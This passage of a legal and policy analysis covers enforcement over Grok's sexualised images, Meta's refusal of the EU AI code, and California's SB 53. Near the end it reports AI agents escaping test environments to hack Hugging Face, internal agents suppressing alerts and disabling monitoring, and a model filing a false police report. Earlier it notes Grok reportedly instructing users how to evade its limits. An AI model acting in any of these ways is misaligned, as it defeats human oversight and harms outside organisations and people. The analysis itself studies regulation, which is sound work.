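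X and xAI restricted Grok twice within ten days of the first message from Ofcom (2026). The restriction of 9 January was weak because subscribers could still make the images, although they leave payment details that police can trace. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes Virginia's later complaint that the change "simply made that generation profitable".

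The restriction of 14 January also applied to subscribers. xAI also blocked users from generating images of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal", according to Claims Journal's *Musk’s SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker’s Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). Grok's limits on those images therefore depended on each country's law.

Nobody can say which authority caused these changes, because so many acted at once. No authority had yet proved a breach or imposed a fine, whereas X changed its checkmark in Europe only after a €120 million fine. Sexual images of children are a crime in most countries, so X could hardly defend them as free speech, and it lost little by restricting the Grok account. The blocks also took users away immediately. Malaysia lifted its block after 12 days and Indonesia after about three weeks, both after X promised better safeguards.

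The restrictions worked only in part. According to the Illinois Attorney General's Office, a group of state attorneys general acknowledged in January that the restrictions seemed to have reduced the number of images, but asked for assurances that the safeguards would last. In early February, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said those people had not consented. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused almost identical requests. Virginia alleges that users could also get around the new limits through Grok's separate app and website. In October, Julie Menin could still make such an image for the New York City Council.

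### Cases still open in December 2026

Ofcom said in February that such investigations typically take months. On 14 October, nine months after opening its investigation into X, it narrowed the case by setting aside its questions about children's access to pornography without making a finding. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that a flaw in X's age checks let some accounts see pornography without proving the user's age. X fixed the flaw immediately after Ofcom raised it. The flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had led to the investigation.

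Ofcom is now examining whether X protected people in Britain from illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. This is the central question about Grok, and focusing on it may save time. But as of the October update, Ofcom had not issued provisional findings, which X has a right to answer before any fine.

The European Commission's case is also unfinished. Suzanne Vergnolle, a legal scholar, calls it a stress test for the Digital Services Act. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) argues that if the Commission cannot get a meaningful result over images of abused children, where there is least doubt that the content is illegal, it has little hope of getting one over disinformation or addictive design.

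France is treating the matter as a possible crime. Prosecutors began investigating X's algorithms in 2025 and extended the inquiry to Grok's sexual images in January 2026. After the search in February, they summoned Musk for questioning. Vergnolle links to a Le Monde report that prosecutors suspected him of encouraging the controversy to increase X's value. The inquiry apparently continues, and it could put individuals as well as the company at legal risk, as the Binance case did.

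In the United States, state and local governments have led the response. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the images "shocking" when he announced his investigation. He sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that a month later he said xAI had deflected responsibility and still let subscribers make some sexualised content. He added that stopping did not excuse what the company had already done. California has apparently not sued.

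Baltimore sued in March under its consumer-protection ordinance (*Complaint*, 2026). Oregon and Virginia sued on 23 November under similar state laws, naming xAI by its newest name, SpaceX Super Intelligence. New Mexico followed on 1 December with an 83-page complaint (Willis, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*, 2026). The complaint names Musk personally and alleges that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the defendants that Grok was prone to making such images. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) notes that the state's announcement gives no dates for the warnings. Those dates could show whether the company knew of the danger before it released the tool.

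The size of the penalties depends largely on how courts count violations. Virginia seeks $2,500 for each wilful violation and New Mexico $5,000. New Mexico says Grok made dozens of images of its residents. If a court counted one violation per image, fifty images would cost xAI $250,000. If Virginia could instead count one violation for each consumer xAI misled about its safeguards, 400,000 consumers would bring the penalty to $1 billion. The states also ask courts to take the profits and order changes to the product. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports their claim that Grok can still make such images and even gives users instructions for getting around its limits. If so, an order to change the product could matter more than the penalties.

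### What the law did not cover

Ofcom is investigating X but not xAI, because the Online Safety Act covers only services on which users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom explained in February 2026 that a chatbot that does none of these things falls outside the Act.

Suppose a man asked the Grok account on X to undress a colleague in a photo, and it posted the picture. X had legal duties because other users could see it. If he made the same picture in the standalone Grok app and kept it on his phone, Ofcom could not investigate how the app had made it. If the picture was pornographic, the app might have had to check his age, but that rule protects children from seeing pornography and does not protect the colleague.

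British criminal law closed part of this gap on 6 February, when creating or requesting such an image became an offence. Users could then be prosecuted, but the Online Safety Act still did not cover the developer that had built the tool without adequate limits. Later that month, the government said it would extend the Act's rules on illegal content to all chatbots, though a new duty would not normally apply to what Grok did in January. Data-protection law may cover more of that conduct, because the British data-protection regulator can examine whether xAI used people's photographs lawfully, even if nobody shared the results. The regulator is investigating both companies.

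A duty in the EU's Digital Services Act fitted the problem better, because it requires X to repeat its yearly risk assessment before adding a feature that could seriously change the risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's three published annual risk reports assessed Grok, though it was already part of the platform. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" because X considered its controls adequate.

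Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's own service or a related system. That seems right for the Grok account that answers users publicly on X, but it's less obvious for the standalone app, which people can use without opening X. The Commission's decision could settle what X must include. Until then, X decides first, and the auditor and the Commission can object only afterwards. Voluntary frameworks have the same weakness, since the developer chooses which risks to cover. The four risks in xAI's current safety framework do not include sexual images.

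A lack of staff may have contributed. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Devin Kim, a former engineer, separately gave the New York City Council a similar account.

### Bans on nudification tools

The scandal led to new laws faster than to rulings under existing ones. Minnesota was the first American state to ban "nudification" technology, which makes realistic fake nudes of identifiable people. The Next Web's *Judge denies xAI’s bid to block Minnesota’s ban on nudify apps* reports that the bill passed 132–1 in the state House and 65–0 in the Senate.

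xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It called the law an overbroad restriction on speech that would force it to strip back Grok's image-editing features. A federal judge refused twice to suspend the law. In a passage that the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes, the court said that a company which "genuinely feared irreparable harm" would have sued sooner. Grok had already changed in Minnesota by the time of the second refusal on 4 September, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. So xAI altered its product while it fought the law, as a legitimate objector should. It then won a temporary victory. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported on 2 October that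 an appeals court had suspended the ban.

The EU's ban reaches much further. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, did not include it. National governments and the European Parliament added it after the scandal, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes. The ban became law in July 2026 and began to apply on 2 December, less than a year after X users started using Grok to undress strangers in images.

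The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans selling or offering an AI system whose purpose is to make child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A general tool such as Grok is also illegal if users can predictably and repeatedly make such images without significant technical changes and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards against foreseeable misuse. The ban applies even if nobody shares the images, which closes the legal gap that had left the standalone app uncovered. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

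The ban is narrower than its name suggests. For adults, it applies only to images that realistically show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and the regulation expressly excludes partly nude pictures in which intimate parts stay hidden. The ban therefore does not cover ordinary bikini pictures, which were among the most common requests in January. The rule on children uses an older directive's definition of abuse material, so it does not cover every sexualised image of a child.

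Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that nine of the biggest nudification sites were still online on the first day of the ban. Their operators may be hard to find or fine, much like the small sites that ignore Ofcom. The Commission can work around them by putting pressure on large technology companies. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, it asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta that day what they were doing to keep such tools off their services. These companies have a lot to lose in Europe, and the Commission can use the Digital Services Act against them if their answers are inadequate.

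Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another law when it had not enforced the existing one. The ban fills a gap in the Digital Services Act, which regulates platforms and gives the Commission little power over a tool outside them. But the ban would not normally apply to images from before December 2026, so the Commission still has to finish the old case.

### xAI's defence

xAI says it was the victim of determined abusers. In the statement that Silverman quotes, the company called sexual images of minors "abhorrent" and said that the people responsible had broken its terms and worked aggressively to get past its safeguards. It said it had tightened protections promptly, and that classifiers now check every request before Grok makes an image and every image afterwards. It also bans offenders and reports them to the police. In July 2026 it sued a man whom it accused of using Grok to create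 child sexual abuse material.

People who ask for such images are responsible for doing so, and in many places they commit a crime. Users of any popular image tool will look for ways around its limits, but many of the requests in January needed no workaround. According to Rankin, Virginia's complaint quotes xAI's own published instructions to Grok, which told it to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "girl" did not necessarily mean a child. xAI also sold a "spicy" mode that turned images into sexualised videos. The other filters that xAI describes might have caught some harmful requests despite these instructions, but in January they evidently missed a very large number.

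In London, Jess Asato, a Labour member of Parliament, is suing xAI for misuse of private information and breaches of data-protection law. Users had made sexualised images of her, including a video in which someone drugs her with chloroform before an assault. xAI removed the video. In its written defence of 29 October, it makes the narrower argument that sensible viewers would recognise the images it left online as fictitious, so the images revealed nothing private about her. It adds that it did not decide what users asked for.

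Asato replies that xAI rewrote users' requests to add graphic details and published the results from an account it controls. If she can prove that, xAI will struggle to present itself as a neutral tool. The point about obvious fakes is stronger in law than it may sound, because privacy claims traditionally concern true information. But a sexual image can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake. The court has not yet ruled.

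### Industry custom as a legal standard

Virginia's complaint accuses xAI of having "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to attract users to Grok. The complaint says most large AI developers design their products so that users cannot make sexualised images. Oregon lists safeguards it considers standard in the industry: adequate red-teaming before release, filters on requests and outputs, independent evaluations, and monitoring of how users get around the rules.

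Several of these practices began as voluntary promises. Red-teaming was among the 2023 White House commitments, which xAI never joined. In 2024, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and others published principles with Thorn, a child-safety group, on keeping child sexual abuse material out of training data and testing whether models can generate it. xAI was not among the original signatories, but a court can still compare its practices with those of the companies that signed.

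In American negligence law, common practice in an industry is evidence of what counts as reasonable care. If most developers filter sexual images, a jury can infer that filters are available, affordable and at least partly effective. A company without filters is not automatically negligent, because it may have made its product equally safe in another way.

The 1932 ruling on the tugboat without a working radio shows how courts treat the opposite situation, in which nearly everyone is careless. In March 1928 that tug, the T. J. Hooper, and a second tug were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, and some other tugs on the route had heard them and taken shelter. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable even though there was no general custom of carrying radios. He reasoned that a whole industry may be too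 slow to adopt a cheap and useful device, so courts "must in the end say what is required".

Hand later turned this way of thinking into a formula. Let *B* be the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. A defendant is negligent if it skips the precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Industry custom is mainly evidence about *B*, the burden of taking precautions. The warnings that New Mexico alleges would be evidence about *P*, the probability of harm, if they came before the release. The quick restriction of the Grok account also suggests that *B* was low, but American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of fault, because doing so might discourage companies from fixing problems. If the company denies that the precaution was possible, a plaintiff can still use the repair to show that it was.

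The EU has put a similar idea into its nudification ban. A recital, which guides how courts read the law, treats safeguards as adequate if they match "state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Examples include cleaning training data, training models to refuse, filtering, and detecting abuse. A developer will have to keep up with the best available methods whether or not it has signed any voluntary commitments. Matching its competitors' safeguards will not be enough if users can still make the images easily.

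A custom may be hard to prove. Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* says the attorneys general recognised that other AI platforms had similar problems, though they thought Grok deserved special attention. xAI could also argue that nudification sites and freely available image models are part of the industry. The states would answer that xAI should be compared with other large developers, and the refusals by ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama support the states' case.

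The states' consumer-protection claims also require different proof from negligence claims. The states must mainly show that xAI and X misled people, for example by advertising "zero tolerance" of child exploitation while knowing that the safeguards were weak. Industry practice may help to show what customers would have expected, or why Oregon calls the conduct unconscionable, but it does not determine whether a statement was false.

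Companies can also weaken a custom by abandoning it together. Several leading developers have dropped or softened their promises to pause dangerous work, so a court would now find less evidence of an industry standard on pausing than it would have in 2024. Hand's ruling would still let the court demand more than the industry's custom, but the court would have less practice to guide it in deciding what a safe developer should do. Companies may also publish fewer details of their safeguards if they expect plaintiffs to quote them.

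A court normally considers custom after someone has suffered harm. The harm from Grok's sexual images was visible within days, and outsiders could test Grok and its competitors by typing the same request into each. Nobody can safely run a similar public test of whether a model would help build a biological weapon, and a lawsuit after an attack would come too late to protect its victims.

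## Meta's refusal to sign the EU code for AI models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to look for severe risks and reduce them in advance, whereas lawsuits over unsafe AI normally begin after someone has been harmed. A voluntary code of practice sets out one accepted way to meet this requirement, and Meta is the best-known developer to refuse to sign it. Meta must still obey the Act, just as X still had to obey the law behind the disinformation code after leaving it.

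### Binding duties and a voluntary code

Article 53 of the Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models (those that can do a wide range of tasks) in the EU to document each model, give businesses that build on it the information they need, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce any severe risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

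These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the articles give little detail on how to meet them. Independent experts supplied that detail in a code published on 10 July 2025. The code has three chapters. Its final version, the fourth draft, contains 40 measures (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025, *The European Union's AI code of practice*).

| Chapter | Duty in the Act | Main things the code asks for |
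|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Article 53 | A standard form that describes the model |
| Copyright | Article 53 | Obeying websites' machine-readable instructions against copying, avoiding piracy sites, limiting outputs that infringe copyright, and handling complaints |
| Safety and security | Article 55 | A safety framework, a risk report on each new model, outside evaluators in most cases, and deadlines for reporting serious incidents |

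The safety chapter largely overlaps with the Seoul commitments. The main difference is that a company must send its framework and risk reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission mainly checks whether they follow the code, and it takes their commitments into account when setting any fines. Signing does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the AI Act. Only formal European standards would do that, and they may take a few more years. The Commission lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

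### Meta's two objections

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal on 18 July 2025. Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* quotes his two reasons, that the code created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and that it contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* quotes him at greater length, including his claim that the EU's approach would slow AI development in Europe, but the extract doesn't identify any measure that Meta found unclear or excessive.

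The complaint about uncertainty is partly right. The copyright chapter asks signatories to obey robots.txt, a file websites use to tell automated programs what they may copy, and "other appropriate machine-readable protocols". Marcelin and Apraxine note that a researcher found six alternatives to robots.txt, and that copyright holders haven't agreed on one. A signatory therefore can't be sure which protocols it must obey.

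Meta has much the same problem outside the code, because the Act requires every developer to identify and respect copyright holders' opt-outs. Meta must now decide how to do this without an agreed method.

On the second objection, the law firm Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* quotes the code's stated aim of helping developers meet their duties "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". That is the drafters' own description, and the code is more demanding than the Act in places. For example, the Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", while the code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Act also requires developers to attack their own models in tests, and the code generally calls for outside evaluators as well.

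But someone has to decide what a general duty means in practice, and the Act lets a company that finds the code excessive propose another way to comply. Meta's objection would be stronger if regulators treated the code as the standard for everyone, and there are signs that they do. The Commission suggests that companies outside the code compare their measures with it and explain any gaps. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects developers to sign the code or comply with its three chapters in another way. The Commission could also give the code general validity through secondary legislation, but it apparently has not done so.

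Google had similar worries but signed. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it warned about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and exposure of trade secrets. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta could have done the same if its objection was mainly about copyright.

Copyright was a sensitive subject for Meta. American authors were suing it over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries to train its Llama models, and companies that sign the code agree to avoid piracy sites. However, Anthropic faced a similar lawsuit and signed all three chapters. Like an objector, Meta refused openly and gave reasons, but they are too general for anyone to answer in detail.

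### What Meta has to show instead

Under Article 55, a developer of the most capable models must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" if it doesn't follow the code. xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright. A company does this by telling the AI Office which measures it has taken and explaining how they satisfy each duty. It should also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the Commission knows less about how it complies.

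Meta doesn't appear to have published any such explanation. It may have given one to the Commission, which must keep what it learns from developers confidential. The best public evidence is Meta's safety framework. The Future of Life Institute reports that the latest version explains in more detail how Meta identifies risks and how its models could cause harm, and that it covers loss of control of a model. Meta also pays outsiders who report flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. But the institute recommends that Meta set measurable thresholds and create a way to audit the framework.

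Meta's refusal has probably done it little harm so far, partly because the Act gives developers until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. This later deadline covers Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, but not its newer models.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not punish a developer that ignored these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has had a series of increasingly severe powers, much like an enforcement pyramid. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office still prefers to start with technical discussions with developers and may use its formal powers when discussions are not enough.

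The mildest formal power is to request documents or information. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires each request to state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for false or incomplete answers. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

The AI Office can also evaluate a model directly. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can have independent experts carry out the evaluation and ask for access to the model, including its source code. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that it can do this when a company's documents are insufficient or when a panel of scientists warns of a systemic risk. This power could be particularly useful against a developer that rejects the code, because the AI Office would not have to rely on the developer's own account of its safety.

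If the Commission finds a problem, it can tell the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *Article 93* calls these measures "requests", but a company that ignores one can face a fine. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter. It did much the same with TikTok's advertising archive under a different law. A recall would have little effect on models like Llama, whose weights many people have already downloaded.

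The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, this limit applies to ignoring requests and refusing access as well as to breaching the main duties. As in X's case, the Commission must issue preliminary findings before it can fine a company, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

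Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so its maximum fine would be around $6 billion, more than 40 times what X had to pay. A young developer with rich investors but few customers would have much less to fear from a fine. If its turnover were €500 million or less, it could owe at most €15 million, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The power to take its model off the market would matter far more than the fine.

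The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers often. Christoph cites a report by the research group Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### The first requests and the planned investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they would prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release.

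More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. She did not name any company, and Meta did not immediately tell Euractiv whether it had received a request, so it is unclear whether the Commission has given Meta the closer scrutiny it promised companies outside the code.

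OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories of the code, are likely to be the first developers to face formal investigations under these rules. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that the two companies were testing escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

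Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the decision could be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced a model evaluation, an order to change or withdraw a model, or a fine under these powers.

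Companies that sign the code can still be investigated, but the planned cases don't show that signing is useless or that Meta is safer. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents themselves. A regulator with a small staff tends to start with problems that companies admit, and a company that hid a similar incident might attract no attention.

### The research exemption

The investigations could fail because both incidents happened during testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Some lawyers therefore argue that the Act doesn't cover either incident.

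But other parts of the Act would make little sense if it ignored everything before a model went on sale. The text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* requires developers to reduce systemic risks that arise while they are building a model, as well as once it is on sale or in use. They must also tell the Commission once they know that a model in progress will be among the most capable, which may be long before its release. Euractiv has also reported that OpenAI notified the EU of its incident under the Act, though the company may have done so only as a precaution.

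The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions" either. The Act defines this as a deliberate trial of an AI system outside the laboratory, so it may not include an agent that escapes by accident and breaks into a real organisation.

Both readings have awkward results. If the exemption is narrow, the Commission could police a test in California on a model that Europeans might never use. If it is broad, the EU's main AI law would not cover the testing period, when a developer knows least about what its model can do. The Commission would have a stronger case if the models were already on sale in Europe when the companies tested them. For a model released later, the Commission could examine whether the developer took the escape into account in its risk assessment before release, which would avoid the question of whether the Act covered the test itself.

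### Whether signing predicts safety

The four full signatories of the code in the 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral, averaged 1.82 points. The four companies that signed none of it, Meta and three Chinese developers, averaged 0.89. Signing may not fully explain this gap, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already held the top three places in the July 2025 index, before the Commission published its list of signatories. The index also counts signing the code as one of its 37 indicators, which slightly favours signatories.

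The other companies don't fit the pattern. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth without signing, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh after signing the safety chapter. Mistral signed the whole code and came last. On safety frameworks, the area closest to that chapter, Meta received a C-, xAI a D and Mistral an F.

Meta's overall grade rose only from D to D+, and the companies it overtook received lower grades than before. Mistral's F may be too harsh. The institute marked the company down for publishing no framework, but the code only requires signatories to send their frameworks to the AI Office and, in some cases, to publish a summary, so Mistral could have a framework that outsiders haven't seen.

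Nine companies are too few to show what effect signing has. The institute reports that Meta, xAI and the three leaders all published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. The EU's deadline applied to Meta whether or not it signed, so the binding duty probably influenced its framework more than the code did. A signature still makes the AI Office's work easier, because the office can check a signatory against a known text. With Meta, the office first has to decide whether the company's own methods are good enough.

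## California's frontier AI law and proposals for stronger rules

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, each large developer writes and publishes its own safety framework and then has a legal duty to follow it. Meta could refuse the EU's code because outside experts had written it, but SB 53 gives developers no outside text to refuse. The law resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that in their model a public agency approves each firm's rules before they become binding, while nobody in California approves the frameworks.

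SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to its findings, the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry practice, but some reported too little to protect the public. The law therefore mostly requires developers that lagged behind to do what their competitors had promised.

### Whom the law covers

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so xAI can't avoid these duties while it belongs to SpaceX.

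Under SB 53, a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few sales is not a "large" developer, however capable its model. It still has to publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause covers only large developers, so the start-up would face no penalty under SB 53 itself for ignoring these duties. The legislature wanted to spare small companies behind the frontier, but the gap also benefits any small company that reaches the frontier.

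A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, and the risks from models the company uses internally. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new model. If this rule had existed in July 2025, xAI would probably have broken it, because it released Grok 4 six weeks before publishing the model card.

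A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The attorney general could reasonably ask whether xAI met this duty when it dropped its numerical limits without explanation in June 2026.

### A developer that promises little

A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it publishes no framework, breaks its own framework, fails to report an incident, or misleads the public about its compliance. Only the attorney general can sue for this penalty.

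Suppose two developers each train a model that answers 10% of dangerous questions about biological weapons. The first developer's framework prohibits releasing a model that answers more than 5%, while the second's allows a release whenever its managers judge the risk acceptable. If both release their models, only the first breaks the law, although the public faces the same danger from both. xAI moved from roughly the first position to the second with its June framework.

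SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds, so publishing an empty framework would violate the law. But the law doesn't specify how low the thresholds must be or what the company must do when a model crosses one.

The penalty, at most $1 million per violation, is also small. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold for being "large" earns $1 million in less than a day. Under the deterrence formula, even a company certain of being punished would not be deterred from a single violation worth more than $1 million to it. The total could be much higher if a court counted many violations, but SB 53 gives nobody the power to stop a release.

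Violations may also be hard to find. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, is more favourable. It describes an approach in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management while public bodies check their claims. It argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules, which could lock in ineffective policies, but that waiting would leave society exposed. A law that produces evidence about the risks lets lawmakers write better rules later.

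This is a good argument for SB 53 as a first law, but the law relies much more on trust than on verification. A developer's framework has to explain how it uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require the developer to use any, or give any agency the right to inspect models. The developer controls most of the evidence the law is supposed to produce, even if it holds the regulator in contempt. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves say California needs a stronger system of evaluation.

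### Protection for whistleblowers

Since the state can't inspect models, it depends heavily on employees to report dangers and violations. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. The developer also may not use contracts to prevent such reports.

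An employee who is dismissed after making a report has to show only that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made each report, and show the reports to their directors every quarter.

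SB 53's whistleblower protection covers few people at a company with a small safety team. If Devin Kim accurately described xAI's safety team to the New York City Council, most of the company's engineers who might notice a problem have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking but not of dangerous conduct that is legal. Kim lost his job more than three months before SB 53 took effect. The newer law also offers no reward for reporting, unlike the bill Julie Menin proposed in New York City.

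### The breakouts of July 2026

SB 53 had been in force for about six months when OpenAI lost control of hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. During the company's evaluation of unreleased models, the agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of it only days later, when Hugging Face told the company. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar breakouts of their own.

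SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. A developer normally has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the attack too minor to qualify as a critical safety incident.

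The definition has four parts. Two require death or bodily injury, one from tampering with or theft of a model's weights and the other from a loss of control. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and materially increases a catastrophic risk. A hack in which nobody was hurt doesn't fit easily into any of these.

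A later incident looks closer to SB 53's provision on deception. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The public may not find out whether OpenAI notified the state under SB 53, because incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries of the reports each year from 2027.

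Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, first proposed a broader law, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that increased the risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had occurred yet, so it would have been more likely to cover the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 started out narrower, and *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened it further.

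On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The legislature had only ten days left in its session to act.

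The request would close an important gap, but OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as model conduct capable of both bypassing another organisation's security and compromising its confidential information. A separate lawsuit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lists an Anthropic model's false report to the Philadelphia police among the year's incidents. OpenAI's definition would probably miss that incident, because sending false information to the police need not involve bypassing security or compromising confidential information.

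### Enforcement through older laws

No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. California's main response to the Hugging Face attack relies on much older laws. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September. On 16 November, almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in San Francisco.

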